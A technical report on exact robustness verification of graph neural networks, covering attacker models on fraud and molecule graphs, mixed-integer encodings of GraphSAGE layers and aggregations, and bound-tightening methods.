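# Exact verification of graph neural networks with SMT and MILP solvers

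## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and what exact verification proves

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges between them, and a list of numbers describing each node. People use GNNs to flag fraudulent accounts, suggest combinations of medicines and predict the properties of molecules. Like other neural networks, a GNN can give a different answer after a very small change to its input, and an attacker can search for such a change. Given a trained network, one input and a description of the changes the attacker may make, an exact verifier either proves that none of them alters the answer or returns one that does.

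### Two ways to fool a fraud classifier

A graph of Amazon customers who reviewed musical instruments is a common benchmark for fraud detection, still used in *Let Relations Speak* (2026), a paper on combining GNNs with language models. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) describes how to build it. Each of the 11,944 nodes is a user, and an edge joins two users who have reviewed at least one product in common. The full graph has two other kinds of edge, for matching star ratings and similar wording, which do not matter here. Users with more than 80% helpful votes count as honest and users with less than 20% as fraudulent. Each user also has 25 attributes, which follow a list in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) that runs from the number of products rated to the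 length of the username.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, trained GNNs on this graph and examined them with their own verifier, GNNev. In one of their examples, a fraudulent user is classified as honest after either a change in username length or the addition of one edge. Their most accurate model, which averages over a node's neighbours, classified 97.55% of the test users correctly. Yet 29.1% of nodes switched class in that model when the username length could vary between 1 and 10 and nothing else could change.

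The username attack is easy, since anyone can pick a new name. Adding a single edge models a fraudster's options less accurately, because a user who reviews one more product gains an edge to everybody else who reviewed it, and several of the user's attributes change at the same time. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 Amazon users for verification, all correctly classified and with between 2 and 200 other users within three steps. The average user in this graph has 29 direct neighbours, so the sample leans heavily towards users with few connections.

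GNNev found similar weaknesses on MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The task is to predict whether a molecule has a certain property. With one edge added or deleted, the averaging model gave false positives in 12.7% of cases. Liu and colleagues concede that the altered molecules may be chemically invalid, which weakens the example a good deal. The result shows that many inputs lie close to the classifier's boundary, but the changes that cross it may not produce real molecules.

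### How the network computes its answer

Write the graph as G = (V, E, X), where V is the set of nodes, E the set of directed edges and X the attribute vectors, one for each node. An undirected edge counts as two directed ones. The networks in this report follow GraphSAGE, the design of Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. Node v starts with the vector h_v^(0), which is simply its attributes. Layer k then computes a new vector for every node from the vectors of the layer before:

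h_v^(k) = ReLU( W_1^(k) · h_v^(k−1) + W_2^(k) · aggr{ h_u^(k−1) : u ∈ N(v) } + b^(k) )

N(v) is the set of nodes with an edge into v. The aggregation function, aggr, combines their vectors into one message by taking their entrywise sum, maximum or mean. The matrix W_1 weights the node's own vector, W_2 weights the message, and b is a vector of constants. Training sets all three, which are then fixed. ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero, and y_v^(k) is the vector before ReLU. The Amazon models have three layers, which map the 25 attributes to 32 numbers, then to another 32, then to one score for each of the two classes.

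The original GraphSAGE, by Hamilton and colleagues, concatenates the node's vector and the message and multiplies the result by a single matrix, which is equivalent to using two matrices. But it also rescales each vector to length one and uses a random sample of the neighbours instead of all of them. The equation above does neither, so a proof about it does not carry over to a deployed system that samples.

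A changed edge affects sum, maximum and mean aggregation differently. If a node's neighbours hold the values 1, 3 and 5, the sum is 9, the maximum is 5 and the mean is 3. Adding an edge to a fourth neighbour with the value 0 doesn't change the sum or the maximum, but it lowers the mean to 2.25 because the mean also depends on the number of neighbours.

For node classification, the last layer omits ReLU, and y_t^(K) holds one score per class for the target node t. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function usually turns the scores into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so a verifier can ignore it. For graph classification, as with MUTAG, the network sums the final vectors of all nodes, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds another vector of constants to get the class scores.

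Each layer carries information across one edge. After one layer, a node's vector depends on its own attributes and those of nodes with an edge into it. After K layers, the target's vector depends on N_K(t), the K-hop incoming neighbourhood of the target t. Nothing further away has any influence, so a verifier can discard the rest of the graph. It can also skip some vectors inside the neighbourhood, because the vector of a node d steps from the target matters only up to layer K − d. In a three-layer network, for example, a node two steps away matters only through its attributes and first-layer vector. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) uses this property.

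The saving is limited when the attacker can add edges or the graph is dense. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* that deleting edges can only shrink the neighbourhood. An added edge can bring in new nodes, so the verifier has to compute the neighbourhood as if every edge the attacker might add were already there. In Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers that many robustness studies use, a node has two incoming edges on average. In the denser Amazon graph it has 29, and three hops at that rate would soon reach most of the graph. Graph classification gets no saving because every node contributes to the total.

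### What the attacker may change

A proof of robustness covers a stated set of changes and no others. The usual way of stating that set goes back to Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, and Liu and colleagues extend it to attributes. It begins with a set F of fragile edges, the node pairs whose edge the attacker may delete or add. A changed graph is admissible if it meets four conditions:

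- Every pair outside F stays as it was.
- At most Δ edges change in the whole graph. This is the global budget.
- At most δ_v of the edges into node v change, for each node v. This is the local budget.
- Each attribute of each node stays within its own interval, which contains the original value.

The edge budgets limit the number of edge changes but not the number of attribute changes, so the attacker may change every attribute of every node at once, as long as each value stays within its interval.

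F determines which edges the attacker can add or delete. Setting F = E allows only deletions of existing edges. Letting F contain every pair of nodes allows any addition or deletion, but the Amazon graph has about 143 million such pairs. In their node classification experiments with added edges, Liu and colleagues therefore picked one missing edge into each node at random and made only those fragile. GNNev's answers are exact for that F, but a node reported as "robust to edge addition" may still be vulnerable to an attacker who can add other missing edges. F also includes or excludes each pair separately, whereas the rules of chemistry apply to all of an atom's bonds together, so for molecules F cannot directly ensure that the altered graphs are valid.

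The global budget complicates the problem because it links the attacker's choices at different nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann studied a family of models that spread information by personalised PageRank, which scores how close other nodes are to a given one. They could compute the exact answer efficiently when there were only local budgets. Adding a global budget made the problem hard, so they computed a bound instead.

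The attacks described so far target a trained model and are called evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, which changes the model's weights. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) treats evasion as the more realistic threat to fraud detectors. The exact verifiers in this report address only evasion.

### Robustness and the worst-case margin

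A network is robust for a target node t if every admissible graph gives t the same class as the original graph does. Hojny and colleagues express this as a minimisation. Let c* be the predicted class and c a rival. The worst-case margin between them is

m(c*, c) = the minimum, over all admissible graphs, of y_t^(K)[c*] − y_t^(K)[c]

If the margin is positive for every rival class, no admissible change can alter the prediction. If it is negative for some rival, the graph that attains the minimum is an attack. If the margin is exactly zero, GNNev's constraints count the tie as a successful attack, while the definition that Lu and colleagues use counts it as robust.

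In an invented example, a one-layer network classifies nodes as "fraud" or "honest". Its margin, the fraud score minus the honest score, equals the aggregated value minus 3. The target node has two neighbours, both with the value 4. Under mean aggregation the margin is 4 − 3 = 1, so the network predicts fraud. Deleting one edge leaves the mean at 4. Deleting both leaves no neighbours, so the aggregated value is 0 by convention and the margin falls to −3. If the attacker can only delete edges, the prediction is therefore robust at Δ = 1 but not at Δ = 2. Lu and colleagues call the largest budget at which a prediction stays robust its robustness radius, which is 1 here. If the attacker can also add an edge from a node with the value 0, that single change lowers the mean to 8/3 and flips the prediction.

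Robustness in this sense does not imply that the prediction is correct. For example, a useless network that labels every user honest, whatever the input, is perfectly robust.

### Why nobody simply tries every case

With edge changes alone the number of admissible graphs is finite, so a computer could in principle run the network on each of them. Take 30 fragile edges and a global budget of 5, with no local budget. The attacker can change no edge, or one, or any set of up to five, which gives 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 + 27,405 + 142,506 = 174,437 graphs. At a millisecond each that takes three minutes, which is perfectly feasible. It stops being feasible quite soon:

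| Fragile edges | Budget Δ | Graphs to check | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 174,437 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 10 | 53 million | 15 hours |
| 124 | 5 | 235 million | 2.7 days |
| 300 | 5 | 19.9 billion | 230 days |

The third row is a realistic case. ENZYMES, another biochemical dataset that Liu and colleagues use, has 600 graphs with an average of 124 edges, and each graph must be verified separately. Enumeration is impossible when attributes vary over an interval of real numbers, because there are infinitely many cases.

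A faster method must avoid checking most of the graphs individually, and how many it can skip depends on the instance. Lu and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete even for one fixed network, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

### A failed attack and a proof

Most work on the robustness of GNNs has relied on attacks, which search for a harmful change to the graph, and has measured how often they succeed. A successful attack is conclusive, since anyone can run the changed graph through the network and see the new answer, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Results can vary widely with the choice of attack. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks against a standard GNN on Cora, with a budget of one edge and targets that the network had classified correctly. The weakest attack,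 a deliberately naive baseline, caused misclassification in 13% of cases, and the strongest in 32%. Using only the weakest would have missed more than half of the vulnerable nodes. Even 32% may understate the true share, because the strongest attack computed its changes on a substitute model instead of the one under attack.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested seven published GNN defences, designing attacks for each with full knowledge of how it worked. Most of the defences did no better, or only marginally better, than an undefended network. In their terms, an attack gives an upper bound on robustness and a certificate (a proof that no attack exists within the budget) gives a lower bound. A certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every admissible graph, including those that no existing attack would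 find.

Verification methods differ in the strength of their guarantees. A verifier is sound if it never reports a non-robust case as robust, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. An exact verifier is both. An incomplete method is sound but may return "unknown" for some cases. A probabilistic method gives a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. Randomised smoothing, for example, does this by classifying many randomly altered copies of the input.

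### Solvers, in brief

Exact verifiers usually describe a successful attack as a list of constraints: the changes stay within budget, the network's values satisfy the layer equation, and some rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one. A solver then checks whether any values meet all the constraints. If it returns "sat", the values it found describe an attack. If it returns "unsat", no such values exist and the network is robust. This convention is general. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes it for the field's annual contest, where a property counts as proven once a tool shows that the property's specification is unsatisfiable.

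The simplest solvers handle SAT, the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends this to formulas that contain arithmetic, such as "if the attacker deletes this edge, then x = 0". Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which comes from optimisation, uses linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent whether an edge has changed.

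MILP solvers and many specialised verifiers use branch and bound. The method picks an undecided fragile edge and splits the problem into two subproblems, one in which the edge changes and one in which it does not. It then quickly computes a lower bound on the margin for each subproblem. If the bound is positive, no graph in that subproblem can be an attack, so the search discards the whole subproblem, which may contain millions of graphs. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem again.

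In practice, verifiers combine these techniques. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, combines fast bounds with branch and bound, and switches to a mixed-integer formulation for some smaller networks. The contest's first specification format was a subset of the standard input language for SMT solvers. The GNN verifier GNNev passes its constraints to Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, while Lu and colleagues' tool, RobLight, runs its own search over the fragile edges.

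## Writing the network and the attacker as mixed-integer constraints

Much of a GNN and its attacker can be written directly as linear constraints in a MILP, because the attacker's budgets and multiplication by trained weights are both linear. The other parts have to be reformulated. An edge that may or may not exist multiplies a neighbour's value by 1 or 0, ReLU changes slope at zero, and the maximum and mean over a node's neighbours are not linear functions of the attacker's choices.

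### Origins in molecular design

Researchers in optimisation and chemical engineering devised most of these constraints for molecular design rather than verification. They wanted to find the molecule with the best value of a property predicted by a GNN, so they treated the atoms and bonds as unknowns and used a solver to search over them. McDonald, Tsay and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-integer optimisation of graph neural networks for computer-aided molecular design*, did this for boiling points. Their formulation goes back to McDonald's master's thesis of 2022 and was, to their knowledge, the first to write a trained GNN as a MILP.

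*Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking* (Zhang, Walz and colleagues, 2023) generalised the encoding from GraphSAGE to any GNN of a similar form whose weights do not depend on the graph. A follow-up, *Augmenting optimization-based molecular design with graph neural networks* (Zhang, Campos and colleagues, 2023), tightened the inequalities and added the encoding to OMLT, an open-source package that translates trained models into constraints. Research on the design problem continues, for example in *Combining Graph Neural Networks and Mixed Integer Linear Programming for Molecular Inference* (2025).

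Verification searches a much smaller space than molecular design because an attacker's graph must lie within a few edge changes of a known graph, while a designer's can be any valid molecule. Hojny and colleagues reused the tightened formulation and added the attack budgets. Liu and colleagues then extended it to max and mean aggregation.

Verification also avoids a problem that takes up most of the symmetry-breaking paper. There are N! ways to number the N atoms of a molecule, and a solver treats each numbering as a different solution. In one six-atom example, Zhang and colleagues added constraints that cut the numberings from 720 to 4. An attacked graph already has numbered nodes, so a verifier doesn't need these constraints.

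### The attacker's variables

For every node v in the target's K-hop neighbourhood and every attribute i, the encoding has a real variable h_v^(0)[i], confined to the interval that the attacker may use:

l_{v,i} ≤ h_v^(0)[i] ≤ u_{v,i}

If the attacker can't change the attribute, the interval's two ends are equal. Liu and colleagues use real variables even for whole-number attributes such as username length. A proof of robustness still holds, since the interval includes every whole number the attribute could take, but an attack found by the solver might require a username of 6.5 letters. Declaring the variable an integer, which MILP allows, would prevent that.

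Each fragile edge (u,v) gets a binary variable p_uv, which is 1 if the attacker changes the edge. The two budgets are sums of these variables:

Σ p_uv ≤ Δ, over all fragile edges

Σ p_uv ≤ δ_v, over the fragile edges into v, for each node v

For an undirected graph, the encoding adds the constraint p_uv = p_vu. Every change then appears twice in the global sum, so Hojny and colleagues double the right-hand side.

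The network's computation depends on which edges are present after the attack, so the encoding uses a variable e_uv that is 1 if the edge between u and v is present and 0 otherwise. The variable p_uv is 1 if the attacker changes a fragile edge. For a fragile edge in the original graph, e_uv = 1 − p_uv, and for a fragile edge not in the original graph, e_uv = p_uv. For all other pairs, e_uv is a constant. Every layer uses the same edge variables because the whole network runs on one graph.

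### Switching a neighbour on and off

Take one entry h of node u's vector, and let z be what it contributes to node v. Then z = e·h, where e is short for e_uv. This is a product of two variables and therefore not linear. But e can only be 0 or 1, and h lies between some known bounds L and U, which the verifier gets by carrying the attribute intervals forward through the layers. Under those conditions four linear inequalities define the product exactly:

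- z ≥ L·e
- z ≤ U·e
- z ≤ h − L·(1 − e)
- z ≥ h − U·(1 − e)

These are big-M constraints. The constants L and U are large enough that an inequality has no effect when e switches it off. Suppose that h lies in [−1, 3]:

| Inequality | With L = −1, U = 3 | Edge absent (e = 0) | Edge present (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≥ L·e | z ≥ −e | z ≥ 0 | z ≥ −1 |
| z ≤ U·e | z ≤ 3e | z ≤ 0 | z ≤ 3 |
| z ≤ h − L·(1 − e) | z ≤ h + (1 − e) | z ≤ h + 1 | z ≤ h |
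| z ≥ h − U·(1 − e) | z ≥ h − 3(1 − e) | z ≥ h − 3 | z ≥ h |

When the edge is absent, the top two rows force z to be 0. The other two rows hold anyway, because h + 1 is never negative and h − 3 is never positive. When the edge is present, the bottom two rows force z to equal h, and the top two only repeat the bounds on h. The signs are easy to get wrong. If the top row read z ≤ L·e, for example, a present edge would require z ≤ −1, so a neighbour with the value 2 would make the constraints contradictory. The solver would return "unsat", and the verifier would report the network as robust without having ruled out any attacks.

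Any sufficiently large constants would be correct when e is 0 or 1, but the choice affects speed. A MILP solver gets its bounds from a relaxation in which e may take fractional values. At e = ½ and h = 0, the true product is 0, but the inequalities above allow z to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The original version by Zhang and colleagues used a single constant M for both directions. Here M would have to be 3, which widens the range to between −1.5 and 1.5. The follow-up paper replaced M with the separate bounds L and U. A wider range weakens the solver's estimate of the margin, so it has to examine more subproblems.

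Some products need no big-M constraints. If the attacker can't change attributes, the values entering the first layer are constants, so L equals U and the top two inequalities reduce to z = h·e, which is already linear. If the attacker can change only attributes, every e is a constant. Hojny and colleagues point out that the GNN is then an ordinary neural network with fixed connections.

A modeller could also give the solver the product e·h directly. Zhang and colleagues compared this "bilinear" version with the big-M version on molecules of four to eight atoms, using networks with two GraphSAGE layers, a sum over the atoms and three ordinary layers. The big-M version reached a proven optimum sooner in 341 of 500 runs, a modest advantage. The comparison is not fully direct, because Gurobi seems to have converted the bilinear constraints into linear ones itself. After the solver's initial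 simplification, the big-M version had more real variables but fewer binary ones, which may explain why it was faster more often.

Liu and colleagues write the same relationship as two rules, with z = 0 if the attacker deletes the edge and z = h otherwise. An SMT solver can take such rules directly. Gurobi can express them with "indicator constraints", which, according to its manual, apply a linear constraint only when a binary variable has a given value.

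### Sum, max and mean

The next step is to combine the contributions into a message. Let m be one entry of v's message and z_u the contribution of neighbour u to that entry, where u ranges over every node with a fixed or fragile edge into v.

Sum aggregation is a single linear equation, m = Σ z_u. An absent edge adds zero, as it should.

For max aggregation the constraint is m = max z_u, and GNNev passes it to Gurobi in that form. According to the manual, each such constraint has an equivalent version made of linear constraints, extra variables and special ordered sets, which limit how many variables in a list may be non-zero. One way to write a maximum by hand uses a binary variable q_u for each neighbour, which marks the neighbour that attains it:

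- m ≥ z_u for every u
- m ≤ z_u + M·(1 − q_u) for every u
- Σ q_u = 1

The first line keeps m from falling below any contribution, and the other two keep it from rising above the marked one. This takes a lot of computation, because a node with 29 neighbours, the average in the Amazon graph, and a 32-entry vector would need 928 of these binary variables for one message. Liu and colleagues suspect that Gurobi's internal translation of the maximum explains why their max models became slower to verify at larger budgets.

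The max encoding is exact only if the node attributes are never negative, because the maximum includes a zero for each absent edge. After a ReLU layer every value is at least 0, so an extra zero changes nothing, and if no neighbour remains the result is 0, as is conventional. The first layer, however, works on raw attributes, which may be negative. If two neighbours have the values −2 and −5 and the attacker deletes the edge from the second, the true maximum is −2 but the encoded one is 0. Yelp, a fraud dataset that Liu and colleagues also use, meets the condition because its attributes all lie between 0 and 1. Attributes rescaled to have an average of zero would not. For those, an absent edge would have to contribute a value below every possible attribute, and the empty neighbourhood would have to be handled separately.

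The difficulty with mean aggregation is that the attacker changes the number by which the network divides. GNNev makes that number, the degree of v, a variable:

- deg = (number of fixed edges into v) + Σ e_uv, over the fragile edges into v
- deg · m = Σ z_u
- −M·deg ≤ m ≤ M·deg

M is the largest absolute value that any contribution can take. If at least one neighbour remains, the last line has no effect, since the absolute value of a mean can't exceed the largest absolute value among its terms. If the attacker removes every neighbour, the second line becomes 0·m = 0, which is true for any m. Without the last line, the solver could set m to a value that flips the class and return an attack that doesn't exist. With deg = 0, the last line becomes 0 ≤ m ≤ 0, so the message must be 0.

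The product deg · m takes the problem outside MILP because both factors are variables and neither is binary. The set of solutions is also not convex, so a point halfway between two solutions may not be a solution. For example, a degree of 1 with a mean of 4 gives a total of 4, and a degree of 3 with a mean of 8/3 gives a total of 8. The point halfway between them has a degree of 2, a mean of 10/3 and a total of 6, which is not a solution because 2 × 10/3 is about 6.67.

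Gurobi has accepted equations of this kind since version 9.0, though according to its support pages, non-convex models are typically harder to solve. *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation* (2025) describes the usual approach. The solver replaces each product with McCormick inequalities, which generalize the four inequalities above by using bounds on both factors. They are exact when one factor is binary, but they only bound the product when the degree can be anything from 1 to 3. To close the gap, Gurobi also splits the ranges of continuous variables, which it calls spatial branching. The search over edges helps too, because once it has fixed every edge into v, the degree is a constant and the equation is linear again.

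Mean aggregation can stay fully linear. The degree is a constant plus a sum of binary variables, so deg · m equals that constant times m, plus a sum of terms e_uv · m. Each term is a binary variable times a bounded real, which the four inequalities can encode. This adds one variable and four inequalities for each fragile edge and each entry of the message. GNNev instead leaves the product deg · m to Gurobi.

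OMLT avoids the issue by not supporting mean aggregation when the graph can vary. It also excludes the graph convolutional network (GCN), an older and very common design that divides each contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, counting each node as its own neighbour. McDonald and colleagues did encode a GCN, for molecules in which an atom has at most four bonds. A pair of atoms therefore has at most 25 combinations of degrees, and one binary variable per combination can select the right divisor. The model remains bilinear because the divisor still multiplies a variable vector. A GCN also needs a larger neighbourhood. Hojny and colleagues note that with two GCN layers, removing an edge three steps from the target can change the degree of a node two steps away, which can change the target's scores.

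### The linear step and ReLU

The vector before ReLU is y_v^(k) = W_1^(k) · h_v^(k−1) + W_2^(k) · m_v^(k) + b^(k). The weights are constants during verification, so one linear equation defines each entry.

ReLU sets h = max(y, 0). If y lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, the encoding uses a binary variable s and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ y
- h ≤ y − L·(1 − s)
- h ≤ U·s

With s = 1, the middle two constraints force h to equal y, and the first allows this only if y is not negative. With s = 0, the first and last force h to be 0, and the second allows this only if y is not positive. For y = 2, setting s = 0 would require 2 ≤ h ≤ 0, which is impossible, so s must be 1. The attacker cannot choose s, since y determines it (except at y = 0, where either choice gives the same h). But y is not fixed in advance, so the solver may have to branch on s just as it does on an edge.

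The binary variable is unnecessary if the bounds show that y is never negative, in which case h = y, or never positive, in which case h = 0. McDonald and colleagues instead split y into a positive part h and a negative part, each at least zero and at most one of them non-zero. Writing the negative part as h − y turns their constraints into the four above.

### Strong and weak objectives

The last constraint says what counts as a successful attack. With c* again standing for the originally predicted class, GNNev's usual constraint is

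max over all c ≠ c* of y_t^(K)[c] ≥ y_t^(K)[c*]

so an attack succeeds if any rival class matches or beats the predicted one. This is the strong objective. A modeller can write it with one binary variable per rival, which selects the rival that has to catch up.

Hojny and colleagues define the worst-case margin for every rival class, but in their experiments they test only the class numbered after c*, or the first class if c* is the last. Liu and colleagues attribute this weak objective to tractability and use it themselves when they compare the two tools. The weak objective is the same as the full one on Amazon, Yelp and MUTAG, which have two classes, but it leaves five of the six rivals untested on Cora, which has seven.

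| Objective | If the constraints are infeasible | If they are feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No admissible change alters the class, so the network is robust | The solution is an attack, or a tie |
| Weak | The chosen rival never catches up, but another might | The solution is an attack, or a tie |

Suppose a network predicts class 2 for a paper in CiteSeer, a citation network with six classes, and some admissible change gives class 2 a score of 1.0, class 3 a score of 0.4 and class 5 a score of 1.7. The network now predicts class 5. The weak objective compares class 2 only with class 3, so this change doesn't satisfy it, and if no other admissible change does, the verifier reports the node as robust. An attack found under the weak objective is genuine, because another class then scores at least as high as the original prediction. But a "robust" verdict here only establishes that class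 3 can't match or overtake class 2. To get the strong guarantee from weak queries, a verifier must run one query for each rival class and find them all infeasible.

GNNev's objective uses ≥, so a tie counts as an attack. Gurobi's *Variables and Constraints and Objectives* explains that the solver does not support strict inequalities, which would be confusing in combination with its numerical tolerances, so GNNev could not have required a strictly higher score. Counting ties as robust would mean requiring the rival's score to be higher by some small fixed amount, which would miss any attack with a smaller lead.

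Hojny and colleagues have the solver minimise the margin instead. They stop it as soon as it finds a graph with a negative margin, which is an attack, or proves a lower bound of at least zero, which rules one out. In the second case they class the instance as robust, so a tie counts as robust.

### A complete encoding of a small case

The invented fraud classifier from the previous section is small enough to write out in full. It has one layer and mean aggregation, and its margin is the message minus 3. The target has two neighbours with the value 4, and the attacker may delete either edge, or add one from a node with the value 0. With Δ = 1 and no local budget, the constraints are:

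- p_1, p_2 and p_3 are binary, and p_1 + p_2 + p_3 ≤ 1
- z_1 = 4(1 − p_1), z_2 = 4(1 − p_2), z_3 = 0
- deg = 2 − p_1 − p_2 + p_3
- deg · m = z_1 + z_2 + z_3
- −4·deg ≤ m ≤ 4·deg
- m − 3 ≤ 0

The attributes are fixed, so the contributions need no big-M constraints. The last line is the objective. If the attacker changes nothing or deletes one edge, m is 4 and the last line fails. If the attacker adds the edge, deg is 3 and m is 8/3, which satisfies all the constraints, so the solver returns "sat" with p_3 = 1. If p_3 is fixed at 0, as it is when the attacker can only delete edges, the constraints are infeasible and the prediction is robust. With p_3 still fixed at 0, raising Δ to 2 makes them feasible again, with p_1 = p_2 = 1, deg = 0 and m = 0.

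### From one node to a whole graph

For graph classification, only the end of the encoding changes. The sum over all nodes and the final matrix multiplication are linear, and the objective compares the resulting class scores. An average over all nodes would also be linear, unlike mean aggregation, because the attacker changes edges and not the number of nodes. Hojny and colleagues add that any ordinary layers after this step fit the same constraints, because each can be treated as a GNN layer on a graph with one node. However, the encoding must include every node at every layer.

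### How large the encoding becomes

Liu and colleagues bound the size of their encoding by 5N²D real variables and N² binary variables, where N is the number of nodes in the target's K-hop neighbourhood and D is the sum of the vector lengths over all layers, including the attributes. For the Amazon network, D is 25 + 32 + 32 + 2 = 91. A neighbourhood of 200 nodes, about the largest in their sample, could in theory require 18.2 million real variables and 40,000 binary variables.

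Actual encodings are much smaller, since only existing and fragile edges need contributions. Contributions still account for most of the size. In the second layer of the Amazon network, a node with 29 incoming edges, all fragile, needs 29 × 32 = 928 contributions. Each has four inequalities, for a total of 3,712 inequalities. The message, the vector before ReLU and the vector after it add only 96 more real variables. The edges add 29 binary variables, which all layers share.

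Liu and colleagues also give 8ND + 2 as the number of constraints. That seems too low, because it grows in proportion to N, whereas the constraints on individual contributions can grow with N². McDonald and colleagues put the number for each layer on the order of N² times the vector length. The figure of N² binary variables covers only the edges. ReLU can add another binary variable for every hidden entry of every node, and max aggregation adds more when the solver translates it. In one of the molecular design problems that Zhang and colleagues solved, the model for a four-atom molecule had 1,027 variables, though some of those describe the chemistry and not the network.

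Long attribute vectors make the encoding especially large when the attacker can change them. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 attributes, so if the encoding follows the layer equation and aggregates before multiplying by W_2, each first-layer edge needs 1,433 products. For sum and mean aggregation, multiplying each neighbour's vector by W_2 first gives the same result, and a network with 32 hidden entries then needs only 32 products per edge.

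## Tightening the bounds on every variable

The big-M constraints for edges and ReLUs are correct with any valid bounds L and U, but narrower bounds usually make the problem faster to solve. Exact verifiers therefore narrow the bounds before the search starts, and sometimes during it.

### Why loose constants enlarge the search

Once the solver's relaxation lets a ReLU's binary variable take fractional values, the output h for an input y can rise as high as

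U · (y − L) / (U − L)

Suppose that y always lies between −1 and 1, and that the margin is 3 − h. With L = −1 and U = 1, h cannot exceed 1, so the margin is at least 2 and the solver has a proof without branching. The constants L = −10 and U = 10 are also valid, but they allow h = 5 at y = 0, where the true output is 0. This would allow a margin of −2, so the solver has to branch on the ReLU's binary variable to rule that out.

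One extra split takes little computation, but in the networks that Hojny and colleagues verified, a molecule of 18 atoms has 576 ReLUs, and errors in one layer carry over to the next. Narrow bounds also determine the sign of more ReLU inputs in advance, which removes the binary variables for those ReLUs.

### Plain interval propagation

The cheapest way to get bounds is to carry the attribute intervals forward through the network, one layer at a time:

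- A neighbour's interval [L, U] becomes [min(0, L), max(0, U)] if its edge is fragile, because the edge may be absent.
- A sum adds up the lower bounds and, separately, the upper bounds.
- A positive weight multiplies both bounds. A negative weight multiplies them and swaps them.
- ReLU replaces any negative bound with 0.

The resulting bounds are always valid but can be loose, because propagation treats all quantities as independent. If h lies in [0, 1], propagation gives h − h the range [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. This excess accumulates, and *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn et al., 2025) reports that in ordinary ReLU networks the big-M constants typically grow exponentially with depth.

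Plain propagation also ignores the attacker's budget. Hojny and colleagues illustrate this with six nodes that have one value each. All weights are 1, all constants are 0, and the layer adds up the values of node 0's neighbours, which include node 0 itself. The attacker may also remove node 0's link to itself.

| Node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | [1, 2] | [2, 3] | [3, 4] | [−4, −3] | [−3, −2] | [−2, −1] |
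| Neighbour of node 0 in the original graph | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

For the lower bound, plain propagation drops all three positive neighbours and adds all three negative ones, which gives −4 − 3 − 2 = −9. For the upper bound, it keeps the positive neighbours and gets 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The interval is [−9, 9], but an attacker would need six edge changes to reach −9.

### Counting only the changes the budget allows

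Static bounds tightening, the first of two methods by Hojny and colleagues, starts from the original neighbours and applies only the most damaging changes that the budget permits. Let ℓ_u be the smallest amount that node u can contribute to an entry of y_v, after multiplication by the weights. Deleting the edge from u changes the lower bound by −ℓ_u, and adding an edge from u changes it by +ℓ_u. The lower bound is then

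b + (the sum of ℓ_u over the original neighbours) + (the sum of the δ_v most negative changes)

If fewer than δ_v of the changes are negative, the last sum includes only the negative ones. The upper bound works the same way with the signs reversed.

Suppose the budget at node 0 is 3. The original neighbours contribute at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The three changes that lower this total most are adding node 3 (by 4), adding node 4 (by 3) and deleting node 2 (by 3), so the lower bound is 6 − 10 = −4. The upper bound stays at 9 because every deletion removes a positive value and every addition brings in a negative one. The interval shrinks from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9].

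The only extra work is sorting the possible changes. Hojny and colleagues report that, for the graphs in their experiments, computing all the bounds took about 0.005 seconds with or without this tightening, compared with about 0.036 seconds for building the model.

### Recomputing the bounds during the search

Branch and bound fixes more edges as it goes down the tree, but the static bounds don't use this information. The second method, aggressive bounds tightening, repeats the static calculation in every subproblem, using the graph with the decisions made so far and letting only undecided edges change. The budget at node v is the smaller of the remaining local and global budgets, so a change in one part of the graph can tighten the bounds in another.

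In the six-node example, four decisions have these effects:

| Decision | Budget left | Bounds for node 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | [−4, 9] |
| Delete the edge from node 1 | 2 | [−3, 6] |
| Keep the edge from node 2 | 2 | [−3, 6] |
| Leave out the edge from node 3 | 2 | [−1, 6] |
| Add the edge from node 4 | 1 | [−1, 4] |

After the last decision, the neighbours are nodes 0, 2 and 4, whose lower bounds add up to 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. The attacker's most damaging remaining move is to add node 5, which lowers the total to −1. The third decision uses no budget because it doesn't change the original graph, but it raises the lower bound from −3 to −1 by ruling out the most damaging addition.

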